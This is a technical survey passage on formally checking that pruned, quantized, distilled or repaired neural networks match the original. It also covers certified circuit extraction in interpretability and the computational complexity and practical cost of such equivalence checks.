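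Even with the padding, the difference at a deleted neuron is the original neuron's entire output. If that output never exceeds 3 in the region, deleting the neuron changes the next sum by at most 0.03 when its outgoing weight is 0.01, but by as much as 6 when the weight is 2. A good pruning rule chooses neurons that contribute little, so it also makes the comparison easier.

Before pruning, a verifier can find some neurons that can be removed without changing the network's function. The simplest case is a neuron whose input is never positive in the region. An upper bound of 0 or less on that input proves that the neuron is always off there, so removing it leaves a network that is strictly equivalent on the region.

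A neuron that is always on may also be redundant, because its output is a weighted sum of the previous layer's values plus a constant. For example, if neurons A, B and C are always on, and A's incoming weights and bias are twice B's plus C's, then A's output is also twice B's plus C's. The engineer can delete A and add its contribution to the outgoing weights of B and C.

Lumpability gives a third kind of exact removal. The term comes from Markov chain theory, where it describes states that one can merge without changing how the rest of the chain behaves. In a ReLU network, two neurons in the same layer are candidates for merging if the incoming weights and bias of one are a positive multiple of the other's. Suppose A = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) and B = ReLU(6x₁ − 3x₂). Then B = 3A for every input, because multiplying by a positive number does not change whether a neuron is on. If the next layer computes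 0.5A + 0.2B, the engineer can replace this with 1.1A and delete B.

The two networks are then equal on the whole input domain, and the proof takes one line of algebra per merged pair. A neuron with hundreds of real-valued weights will rarely be an exact multiple of another, so exact merging probably removes few neurons from an ordinary trained network. Engineers can also merge neurons that are almost proportional, but they then need an ε-check, as with any other pruned network.

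### Reusing the original's proof

If only one known property matters, a proof of it for the original network can help prove it for the edited one. *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) does this for quantized and pruned networks. Its solver searches for a violation of the property by assuming that particular neurons are on or off until the assumptions lead to a contradiction. If it reaches a contradiction with three neurons off, it drops those assumptions one at a time and may find that the first neuron being off is enough by itself. The result is a minimal unsatisfiable core, a set of contradictory assumptions that stops being contradictory if any one of them is removed.

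The cores rule out every case in which a violation could occur. MUC-G4 puts the edited network's weights into each core and tests it again. If every core is still contradictory, the property holds for the edited network too. If a core is no longer contradictory, the solver searches only the cases that core had ruled out.

After quantization, at least 95% of the cores remained valid in about 94% of the tests on collision-avoidance networks, and MUC-G4 was on average 14.1 times as fast as the same solver starting afresh. Pruning invalidated more of the cores. Li and Li removed 20% of the connections from MNIST networks, the largest of which had two layers of 100 neurons. At least 80% of the cores remained valid in fewer than half of the tests, and fewer than 20% remained valid in a sixth of them. The average speedup was still 9.2 times, although three cases became much slower.

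Li and Li compared MUC-G4 with their own plain solver, so the speedups do not show that it beats a leading verifier. They acknowledge that MUC-G4's overall performance may not be satisfactory and suggest using a leading verifier for the individual cases instead. They also left the remaining weights unchanged after pruning, and retraining would probably invalidate more cores.

### What pruning does to robustness certificates

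A robustness certificate proves that a network gives the same label to every input within some distance of a given one. Pruning first attracted verification researchers because it makes networks small enough to certify. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020) built pruning into training for this purpose, which allowed the tools of the time to verify some networks they could not otherwise handle.

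Such a certificate applies to the pruned network, but a theorem in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) shows how it can carry over to the original. If no score differs between the two networks by more than τ anywhere in the region, the correct class's lead shrinks by at most 2τ, as with an ε-bound. For example, if the pruned network's lead is always at least 1.5 and τ is 0.4, the original's lead is at least 0.7, so it gives the same label. The argument also works from the original to the pruned network. It needs a proven value of τ, which an ε-equivalence check provides.

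Without such a bound, engineers have to certify the pruned network itself, and pruning may or may not make this easier. Le and Cao (2026), in *Verifying Local Robustness of Pruned Safety-Critical Networks*, tested small convolutional networks on MNIST and on a NASA dataset for recognizing frost in images of Mars. They trained ten networks for each dataset, pruned each by 10% to 80%, and retrained them until they reached the required accuracy. They then gave the verifier α,β-CROWN five minutes per image to try to certify 100 images for each network. The table shows the average number of images certified, with the standard deviation across the ten networks.

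| Weights pruned | MNIST, radius 0.007 | Mars frost, radius 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3 ± 28.9 | 67.5 ± 4.9 |
| 20% | 41.6 ± 26.8 | 68.5 ± 7.1 |
| 40% | 59.7 ± 27.1 | 70.1 ± 4.2 |
| 60% | 44.2 ± 27.2 | 70.7 ± 4.6 |
| 80% | 16.6 ± 14.3 | 71.1 ± 5.4 |

Le and Cao conclude that light pruning helps on MNIST and heavy pruning helps on the Mars images. The evidence for the MNIST claim is weak. With only ten networks and such a large spread, each MNIST average is uncertain by about nine images, so a gain of five images at 40% pruning could easily be chance. The loss of 38 images at 80% is much too large to be chance. The gains on the Mars images are steadier but small, and they disappear at larger radii. At radius 0.0009, the unpruned networks did as well as the best pruned ones.

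Accuracy barely changed in these experiments. The MNIST networks stayed at about 99.4% at every level of pruning, including the level at which most of the certificates disappeared, so an engineer who checked only accuracy would have missed the loss. A missing certificate may mean that the network is less robust or that the verifier ran out of time, and the counts do not separate the two. A network can also gain certificates while changing its answers on other inputs, so Le and Cao's results do not directly measure equivalence.

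### Distilled networks

A distilled network, or student, learns from the outputs of the original, its teacher. Even if it learns the same function, it may compute it differently. In a small example, both networks take one input x between −10 and 10. The teacher computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is the absolute value of x. The student computes 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 10) + 10, which equals the teacher's output throughout this range. For x = −3, the student's output is 0 − 7 + 10 = 3, and for x = 3, it is 6 − 13 + 10 = 3.

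The two networks' first neurons match, but their second neurons, ReLU(−x) and ReLU(x + 10), are unrelated. Bounding the two outputs separately with plain intervals gives a range of −30 to 30 for their difference. Tracking the difference neuron by neuron gives a wider range, −40 to 40, because the method pairs the two unrelated neurons and then has to correct for the mismatch.

Splitting the region at 0 solves the problem because both networks compute −x on the negative half and x on the positive half. Exact methods such as MILPEquiv and NNEquiv work this way and do not need matching neurons, but the student's neurons add cases to check.

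Formal results on teacher–student pairs are scarce. The main ones come from Baninajjar and colleagues, who compared decision margins at the outputs. For some CIFAR10 images and heart recordings, they proved that the student correctly classifies every point in a small ball around the input that the teacher correctly classifies.

CoMPAQt's correction could in principle also work for a student. The device would use the student's answer when its lead is above a threshold and run the teacher otherwise. A useful threshold would be hard to compute, because CoMPAQt depends heavily on the constraints that tie each neuron to its counterpart. Without them, the threshold could be so high that the device would run the teacher almost every time. It may be more practical to prove the required safety properties of the student directly.

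### Targeted edits and provable repair

Checking a direct weight edit requires a claim with two parts. Let R be the set of inputs on which the engineer wants new behavior, and T the set of acceptable new outputs for those inputs.

- For every x in R, g(x) is in T.
- For every other x in the input region, f(x) and g(x) are equivalent.

The neuron from the running example fires when at least two of its three inputs are 1. Suppose it should now also fire on (1,0,0). Raising the weight of x₁ from 1 to 2 achieves this, because the neuron then fires when 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is at least 2. The miter of the old and new neurons outputs 1 only on (1,0,0), which is the only input in R. To check that the neurons agree outside R, the engineer combines the miter with a small circuit that outputs 0 on R, as with don't-care conditions. The resulting formula has no solution, so they do agree there.

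No choice of weights and threshold makes this neuron stay off on (1,1,1) while leaving its output on the other seven inputs unchanged. The neuron must still fire on the three inputs with two 1s, so each pair of weights must add up to at least the threshold. All three weights together then add up to at least one and a half times the threshold. The threshold must be positive because the neuron stays off on (0,0,0). So the neuron fires on (1,1,1), and the engineer has to add another neuron to prevent it.

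With real-valued inputs, the two parts of the claim can also conflict at the edge of R. A ReLU network's output is continuous, so it cannot be 0 everywhere outside R and 1 everywhere inside. The claim must either leave a narrow buffer around R where neither part applies or allow a small ε outside R.

Provable repair looks for an edit that satisfies such a claim. The edit is easiest to make in the last layer, because that layer's outputs are linear in its weights. Suppose the last hidden layer returns (2, 1) for a misclassified image. The correct class has weights (0.5, 0) and so scores 1.0, while the winning class scores 1.4. To put the correct class ahead by 0.1, the changes a₁ and a₂ to its weights must satisfy 2a₁ + a₂ ≥ 0.5. The engineer adds another inequality for each image whose label should stay the same. A linear program finds the smallest change that satisfies them all, or proves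 that none exists. With only the first inequality, the smallest total change is to raise the first weight by 0.25.

Changing an earlier layer is harder because it can switch later neurons on or off. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoided this in 2021 by using two copies of the weights. The original copy determines which neurons are on, and the edited copy computes their values, so the output is again linear in the weights of the edited layer. They could also repair whole regions of inputs in which no neuron switches on or off. The output is linear in the input within such a region, so satisfying the inequalities at its corners satisfies them throughout.

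These linear programs guarantee the new behavior, but they preserve the old behavior only on the inputs or regions that the engineer lists, so the second part of the claim needs a separate equivalence check. If the input region and R are both boxes, the part outside R splits into at most two boxes per input, and a tool such as VeryDiff can check them one at a time. That means up to ten boxes for a network with five inputs, and up to 1,568 for an image with 784 pixels, most of them very large.

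Another option is to guarantee the second part by construction. Fu and Li proposed in 2022 to leave the original network alone and add a small patch network that responds only in and around the faulty region. A simplified version for one input shows how this works. To add 0.5 to the output for x between 2 and 3, the engineer first builds a switch:

s(x) = ReLU(1 − 10·ReLU(2 − x) − 10·ReLU(x − 3))

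Between 2 and 3, both inner terms are 0 and the switch s(x) is 1. At 1.9 and 3.1, one inner term reaches 0.1 and the switch falls to 0, where it stays farther out. The edited network is f(x) + 0.5·s(x), so it is strictly equal to the original below 1.9 and above 3.1. From 1.9 to 2 and from 3 to 3.1, the edit adds between 0 and 0.5.

A box with n inputs needs a switch with 2n + 1 neurons, one for each side and one to combine them. The proof doesn't use the original network's internals, so that network can be any size. But the engineer has to describe R with inequalities on the inputs, which is practical for sensor readings and much less so for images or questions to a language model.

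### Matching the check to the edit

The last column gives the largest network in the tests described so far, but some claims about that network may not have succeeded. The regions also differ, so a larger network does not always mean a stronger result.

| Edit | What survives | Usable check | Largest network tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, bounded error | Every neuron | QEBVerif | 4 layers of 1,024, near given images |
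| Quantization, same label on all inputs | Every neuron | CoMPAQt, with the original as a fallback | 2 layers of 50, or a small convolutional network |
| Flipped bits in one parameter | All other parameters | BFAVerifier | 5 layers of 1,024, near given images |
| Pruning, bounded error | The remaining neurons, after padding with zeros | VeryDiff, SimCert | 5 layers of 2,048, with 30 pixels varying |
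| Pruning, same property | Part of the original's proof | MUC-G4 | 2 layers of 100, near given images |
| Distillation | Only inputs and outputs | Exact encodings, joint margin bounds | Small image and medical classifiers, near given inputs |
| Targeted edit | Everything before the edited layer | Linear program inside R, equivalence check outside | Depends on the equivalence check |
| Added patch | The whole original network | Algebra | No limit, if inequalities describe R |

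## Checking an extracted circuit against the full model

Engineers prune networks to reduce computation, but interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work inside, prune them to find a small set of parts that produces one behavior, such as recognizing a stop sign. They call this set a circuit, although it consists of neurons or similar parts rather than logic gates. To test a candidate circuit, they switch off everything outside it, often by setting those outputs to zero, and compare the result with the full model. When the outputs are set to zero, the circuit is equivalent to a pruned network padded with zeros, so claiming that it is "faithful" to the model means claiming ε-equivalence.

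Researchers have mostly tested whether a circuit matches the full model by running both on sample inputs and reporting the average agreement. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) instead looked for the inputs on which the two differ most. One of the three circuits it tested is supposed to explain how the language model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to" with the right name. The circuit failed to match the model on a significant fraction of such sentences.

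### Certifying a circuit across a region

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the samples with a proof. Let f be the full model and c the circuit, with every part outside it fixed at a constant. The circuit is input-robust if

‖c(x) − f(x)‖ ≤ ε for every x in the region,

where the region consists of small balls around chosen inputs. To check this, they join the model and the circuit into a product network with one shared input, and the verifier α,β-CROWN bounds the difference between the outputs.

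A greedy loop then finds the circuit. It starts with the whole model and tries to remove one part at a time, from the last layers to the first. If the verifier certifies that what remains still agrees with the full model, the removed part stays out. Otherwise the loop puts it back, so the circuit can also include parts that were kept only because the verifier ran out of time.

Hadad and colleagues tested the loop on MNIST, CIFAR-10, German traffic signs (GTSRB) and TaxiNet, where a network guides a taxiing aircraft from runway images. The parts were neurons for MNIST and filters, which detect small visual patterns, for the others. Each circuit had to hold within a radius of 0.001 to 0.015 around three images, with the radius depending on the dataset. For comparison, they ran the same loop but tested each circuit on only the three images instead of using the verifier. The table gives averages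 over at least 100 circuits per dataset.

| Dataset | Parts in the model | Sampled circuit | Faithful across the region | Time | Certified circuit | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 parts | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 parts | 2,971 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 parts | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 parts | 991 s |
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 parts | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 parts | 612 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 parts | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 parts | 180 s |

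All the certified circuits were necessarily faithful across the region, because the loop accepts only certified removals. Achieving this took at most about three extra parts on average. The sampled circuits scored low partly because their test was weak. Testing random or adversarial points inside the balls would probably have rejected many of them in seconds, but it could not have certified the rest.

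The relation is also weak. For the three classifiers, only the correct class's score had to match, so another class could still score higher. The match had to be within 2 points on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and within 5 on GTSRB. Hadad and colleagues tried two other relations on MNIST.

| What must hold | Sampled circuit | Faithful across the region | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winning class stays ahead of the runner-up | 5.2 neurons | 73% | 12.0 neurons |
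| The correct class's score matches within 2 | 12.6 neurons | 19.2% | 15.8 neurons |
| All ten scores match within 4 | 25.6 neurons | 6% | 28.1 neurons |

With the last relation, the certified circuit includes most of the network. Increasing the region's radius from 0.01 to 0.05 under the original relation also enlarged the certified circuits, to 28.8 of the 34 neurons, and none of the sampled circuits was faithful at the larger radius.

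These runs might be faster with a differential verifier such as VeryDiff, because a circuit keeps the original's remaining weights exactly.

### Replacing the rest of the model

Setting the parts outside the circuit to zero is somewhat arbitrary, because some of them may never output zero in normal use. Researchers often use each part's average output instead. Hadad and colleagues define a stricter test, patching robustness. The circuit runs on a fixed input x, while the parts outside it take the values they would have on another input z. The circuit's output must stay within ε of the model's output on x for every z in the region. To check this, they feed x to the circuit and z to a full copy of the model, then wire the outputs of the copy's non-circuit parts into the circuit.

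Depending on the dataset, circuits found with zeros passed this test in 38% to 58% of cases, and those found with averages in 33% to 63%. These figures exclude checks that timed out, which made up 31% of the checks on CIFAR-10. The certified version always passed but took 176 to 5,409 seconds per circuit. On CIFAR-10, where the tolerance was only 0.1, it kept about 66 of the 72 filters, so the result showed little about which filters matter.

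### Four meanings of "minimal"

A smaller circuit is usually easier to understand, but "minimal" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network of six parts and two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂. The parts are v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂ (where ⊕ is XOR), and v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂, which is always 0. The network outputs the XOR of all six, which is x₂ because equal signals cancel. A circuit counts as faithful if it outputs x₂ for all four input combinations.

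| Kind | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular part breaks it | All six parts |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | v₁ |

The paper's example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal is v₁ to v₅, but this circuit is also locally minimal, because removing any one of the five changes the output.

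On this network, the greedy loop can remove only v₆, whatever order it tries the parts in, because removing v₂ alone leaves v₃ with nothing to cancel it. The loop stops with five parts when one would be enough. Neurons with opposite effects can cause the same problem in a real network.

Hadad and colleagues prove that the loop reaches a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. The toy network violates this condition, because v₁ alone is faithful but adding v₂ makes it unfaithful. The condition holds when the circuit must pass the input and patching tests together, the patching region contains the input region, and the network can produce any mixture of the activations it produces on separate inputs. The last requirement is hard to meet, because neurons that take input from the same pixels rarely vary independently.

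Under the same condition, they can also compute a lower bound on the size of the smallest faithful circuit. Suppose removing part A breaks the model, and so does removing B and C together. Every faithful circuit then contains A and at least one of B and C, so it has at least two parts. For the MNIST network, they checked every group of up to three neurons, which takes up to 6,579 queries per image. In some runs, the greedy circuit was the same size as the lower bound.

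### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

A certified circuit identifies parts that are sufficient near a few inputs, but it doesn't explain how they work. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) uses an explanation of a whole network to prove a minimum accuracy over all inputs. A proof based on a better explanation should need less computation.

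The experiment used 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, trained to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. A transformer's attention step sets how much weight each item in the input receives. In these networks, each number receives about 3.4 times as much weight as a number that is smaller by 1, and the network copies the number with the most weight to its output.

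| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also bound several parts separately | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without separating averages from deviations | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first. It relies on a theorem that, for this architecture, if the network is right on certain simpler inputs built from a sequence's own numbers, it is also right on the sequence. The later proofs lose accuracy because they separately bound terms that depend on the same number, as equivalence checking does when it uses separate intervals. Separating each term's average from its deviations recovers some of that accuracy.

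The proof has to assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues found that these assumptions compound. Approximating one product of matrices as a whole gave a small error, but when they approximated each matrix separately, the error bound was orders of magnitude above the actual error and the accuracy bound became useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel in practice.

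These transformers had no layers of ordinary neurons. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies such a layer, with 512 neurons, in a network that adds two numbers and returns the remainder after division by 59. The researchers found that the neurons approximate an integral, each contributing the area of one rectangle under a curve. They used this to bound the approximation's relative error without running every input. The bounds were 0.48 to 0.70, while the actual errors were 0.03 to 0.05. A bound below 1 is still somewhat informative, but these are more than ten times too high.

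Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, came closest to an equivalence check. Their networks combine two reorderings of five objects into one, which gives 14,400 possible inputs. From each trained network, they built an idealized network that follows their explanation exactly. They computed how far the correct answer leads the others in the idealized network and how much the real network could reduce that lead. Wherever the lead is larger than the possible reduction, the real network is also right.

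Because of the task's symmetry, one run is enough to check the idealized network on every input. The whole proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running all the inputs. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks and gave no guarantee for about half. Wu and colleagues found on inspection that many of the networks where it failed did not follow the explanation. An earlier explanation of the same networks, which its proponents had supported with experiments on the networks' internals, gave an accuracy bound of 0% for all 100.

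### Can explanations supply the internal matches?

SAT sweeping and differential verification both need matching points inside the two networks, and retraining or distillation can leave few of them. If both networks carry out the same algorithm, an engineer could compare each one with an idealized version of that algorithm instead of comparing them with each other. For example, if the original network's scores stay within 0.3 of the idealized version's and the edited network's stay within 0.4, the two networks' scores differ by at most 0.7, even if no neurons correspond. Similarly, if accuracy proofs show that two networks are each right on at least 95% of inputs, the networks must agree on at least 90%. Wu and colleagues' networks started from different random weights, so such proofs do not depend on shared weights.

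This idea is promising for distilled networks, but none of these studies compares a network with an edited version of itself. Wu and colleagues also fitted a separate idealized network to each trained one, whereas the bound on scores requires the same reference for the original and edited networks. Their explanation covered only about half the networks, and the task was simple enough to check by running every input.

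Circuits are less reliable as matches. In the toy network, v₁ alone and v₂ with v₄ are both faithful, so finding different circuits in the original and edited networks does not show that their behavior differs. Finding the same circuit in both does not show that they behave the same either, because the edit may have changed how the other parts affect the output. Each network needs its own certificate, and the certificates' tolerances add up. SAT sweeping could not use such approximate matches.

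Model size is another obstacle. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that certified circuit discovery and compact proofs still work only on small models. Hadad and colleagues say current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models, and expect their method to improve as verifiers do. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of typical behavior, but this would give up the guarantee.

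Writing each explanation by hand is also slow. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes generating the proofs from a crosscoder, a tool that learns one set of features to describe the activations in many layers. At each layer, the proof multiplies the previous error bound by the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference, then adds the layer's own error. If each layer can double a difference and adds an error of 0.1, the bound exceeds 100 after ten layers. On a language model with 33 million parameters, the method gave a useful bound for a single layer of neurons but not for the whole model.

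Other recent work covers larger models by proving narrower claims. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies pretrained transformers and extends observations about single attention heads from one input to a small neighborhood around it. In one of its examples, a standard pruning rule would delete the head that tracks a repeated word, which would reduce accuracy on adversarial inputs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that a search returns the same circuit after limited changes to the dataset, but not that the circuit agrees with the model.

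In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) used a solver to prove that small circuits for closing quotation marks and brackets were equivalent to a specified function on a limited set of inputs. To do something similar with a model the size of GPT-2, Somani removed its normalization layers, replaced the attention heads in the circuit with short programs and recalibrated their outputs. The resulting quotation-mark circuit passed the check with three connections. For brackets, a circuit extracted without such replacements was exact only when it kept all 144 heads. Somani states that the proof for the larger model covers only the recalibrated version, so applying it to the original would take another equivalence check.

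## Estimating whether a check can finish

Many of the checks described so far ran out of time, some on networks with only a few hundred neurons. Complexity theory describes how hard equivalence checking can get in the worst case, but actual running times depend more on the particular networks and input region. Engineers can partly estimate these times before starting a solver.

### Equivalence of ReLU networks is coNP-complete

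A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. Deciding whether two networks differ is in NP. For quantized networks, the evidence is an input on which they differ. For real-valued ReLU networks, it can be a list of which neurons are on. Once that list is fixed, both networks are linear, and a linear program can find an input on which they differ. Deciding whether two networks are equivalent is the opposite problem, so it is in coNP, where every "no" answer has short evidence. Nobody knows a kind of short proof that works for every pair of equivalent networks.

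*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021), which introduced NNEquiv, proved that ε-equivalence is coNP-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in coNP. The proof turns each instance of single-network verification, which was already known to be NP-complete, into a question about two networks.

A direct translation from 3-SAT gives the same result. 3-SAT is the problem of satisfying a formula whose clauses have three terms each. Each variable a becomes a network input between 0 and 1. The first layer computes ReLU(2a − 1) for the term a and ReLU(1 − 2a) for the term ¬a, so at most one of the two is positive. For each clause j, let sⱼ be the sum of the values of its three terms. The network's output is

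g = ReLU(1 − Σⱼ ReLU(1 − sⱼ))

If an assignment satisfies the formula, entering it as 0s and 1s makes every sⱼ at least 1, so the inner ReLUs are all 0 and g is 1. If no assignment satisfies the formula, then for any input, reading values above ½ as true and the others as false leaves at least one clause with no true term. That clause's sⱼ is 0, so its inner ReLU is 1 and g is 0.

Equivalence checking can be hard even when one of the two networks is trivial. Suppose the original network always outputs 0 and the edited network is g. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the two are equal on every input; otherwise, they differ by 1 on some input. A program that could decide ε-equivalence for any ε up to 1 could therefore decide 3-SAT. The same construction works for top-1 equivalence. If the original network returns the scores (0.5, 0) and the edited network returns (0.5, g), the second class can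 score higher only if the formula is satisfiable.

### Quantized networks are no harder in theory

Henzinger and colleagues showed in 2021 that one form of verification for quantized networks is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, and most theorists expect it to be larger, so the result suggested that quantization makes verification harder.

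In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) argue that this is a misunderstanding. They attribute the increase to bit-vector logic, the language Henzinger and colleagues use to state properties. It can refer to individual bits, while most verifiers accept only linear inequalities. Their results also show that the richer language is not enough by itself to produce the increase.

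| Network | Linear inequalities | Bit-vector logic |
|---|---|---|
| Already quantized | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Full precision, with the number of bits given separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard |

The increase occurs only when the language is richer and the number of bits is given as a separate part of the problem. The number 1,000,000 takes seven digits to write, but it can specify values that are a million bits long. A counterexample may then be exponentially longer than the description of the problem, so it no longer counts as short evidence. This cannot happen on a chip that always uses 8 bits. The theorems concern single networks, but the argument also applies to two, because a counterexample is still one input of fixed length that a computer can check by running both networks.

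### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-completeness does not determine how fast the running time must grow, so theorists rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It states that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on some formulas with n variables. If ETH is true, the translation above implies that some equivalence queries also take time exponential in the number of network inputs.

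OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm that an internal Claude model found without human input, along with a proof in the proof checker Lean. The algorithm also counts the satisfying assignments. Simpler proofs soon followed, including an 18-page one by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass that Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

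The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Apart from a polynomial factor, it is

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. For a million variables, it is about 0.97n if we take logarithms to base 2 and ignore the hidden constant.

Lower bounds that assumed ETH have lost their support, but Fortnow points out that this does not make them false. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, show that many of them still hold in a slightly weaker form under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. This hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, and the new algorithms are consistent with it. P versus NP also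 remains open, so a polynomial-time algorithm for equivalence checking has not been ruled out.

The new algorithms do not help practical solvers. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved Anthropic's algorithm and estimated that, for formulas with as many clauses as variables, it would overtake the best existing algorithms at about 2^420 clauses. The universe contains about 2^266 atoms. Majdoddin also proved that better constants cannot close the gap for a broad class of similar algorithms. Procedures that are too slow ever to run are known as "galactic algorithms", a term Recht (2026) uses in *Galactus the Devourer*.

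Miters are also at a disadvantage because n in the new running time is the number of variables in the formula, and translating a circuit into clauses adds a variable for every gate. An 8-bit neuron with 100 inputs has 800 input bits but about 12,000 gates. The algorithm would beat trying all 2^800 inputs only if its exponent were less than a fifteenth of the number of variables.

In practice, solvers improve mainly through better engineering of existing ones, increasingly with AI's help. According to *LLM For Algorithm Design，华为联合团队斩获SAT 2026大赛AI赛道冠军*, by the technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), the 2026 SAT Competition had a new track in which an AI-tuned solver could win only by beating the best solver made without AI. The Huawei-led team in that report won on satisfiable formulas, whereas an equivalence proof needs the answer "unsatisfiable".

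### Why the worst case is a poor guide

Circuit size alone is a poor predictor of running time. SAT sweeping could handle an encryption circuit with hundreds of thousands of gates because of shared structure, while SAT solvers failed on 16-bit multipliers with about 1,500 gates each.

Registers, which store bits between clock cycles, also make chips easier to check. A modern chip has billions of gates, but engineers rarely need one miter for all of them. If they can match each register in one version with a register in the other, they only have to compare the logic that computes each register's next value. A neural network could be split by layer in the same way if the values passed between layers stayed exactly equal, but quantization and retraining change those values.

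For neural networks, the hardest claims to check tend to be those that are barely true or barely false. Suppose two networks with five inputs differ by at most 0.10 anywhere in the region, and a verifier's first bound on the difference is 0.42, an excess of 0.32. Suppose also that halving every input range halves the excess.

| Claimed ε | Halvings of every range | Parts to check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
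| 0.15 | 3 | 32,768 |
| 0.11 | 6 | About 1 billion |

A good verifier would split only the parts where its bound is still too high, so the real numbers would be lower. Even so, tightening ε from 0.15 to 0.11 barely changes the guarantee but can make the proof thousands of times longer. A claim of ε = 0.05 is false, and running the networks on sample inputs might refute it in seconds. The engineer should choose a larger ε if the safety requirement allows it.

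### Estimating the cost of a check

The following measurements are cheap compared with a full check. The limits are rough and come mostly from the experiments described so far.

| Measurement | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Input bits that can vary | With up to about 36, run every input |
| Largest difference found by sampling | If it is at least ε, the claim is false; if it is just below, expect a slow check |
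| Unstable ReLUs | With a few dozen, an exact encoding may finish |
| Distance between the weights | If it is small, use differential verification |
| Gates left after merging | With up to a few million, try a SAT solver |

Exhaustive testing comes first because it needs no solver. At a million inputs a second, testing every setting of 36 free bits takes about 19 hours, and each additional bit doubles the time. For larger regions, the engineer runs both networks on random inputs, then on inputs chosen by an adversarial attack. These tests either refute the claim or show roughly how much slack it has.

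Unstable ReLUs switch between active and inactive within the input region, and each one can double an exact solver's work. Propagating bounds once through each network gives an upper limit on their number. According to Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, the mixed-integer tool MILPEquiv worked well on small cases such as two networks with 84 ReLUs in total.

Exact methods can have more difficulty when the two networks are similar. If a neuron switches on at x = 0.500 in the original network and at x = 0.501 in the edited one, splitting the input range at both points leaves a piece only 0.001 wide. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues found that such nearly identical splits can double the work, and that linear programming solvers can make numerical errors on very small pieces. Their tool, NNEquiv, therefore uses exact fractions to confirm that a piece is empty before discarding it. For networks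 that differ only by shortened weights, they recommend ReluDiff's approach instead.

Weight distance indicates whether that approach is likely to work. On the rice classifiers, VeryDiff gained most when the total weight difference was below 20. That number depends on the network's size and scaling, so an engineer should compare several edits of the same network rather than use 20 as a general limit.

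The relevant numbers for a SAT check are how many gates remain after structural hashing and how many of those belong to multipliers or adders.

These measurements don't replace a trial run. The engineer can start with a very small region, double its width several times and record how long each check takes. If the times are 1, 10 and 100 seconds, the check after three more doublings would take more than a day at that rate. This extrapolation is unreliable near the point where the claim becomes false, but it helps identify hopeless cases early.

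### A language model with 8 billion weights

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Consider a model with 8 billion weights of 8 bits each. Processing one token uses nearly every weight once. A general 8-bit multiplier takes about 350 gates, so the multiplications alone need

8 billion × 350 ≈ 3 trillion gates per token

This is somewhat too high for a model with fixed weights, because multiplying by a constant takes fewer gates. The estimate for the 8-bit neuron was 120 gates per weight, including additions, which gives a total of about 1 trillion gates. That total still leaves out normalization, softmax, and the products of computed values in the attention steps.

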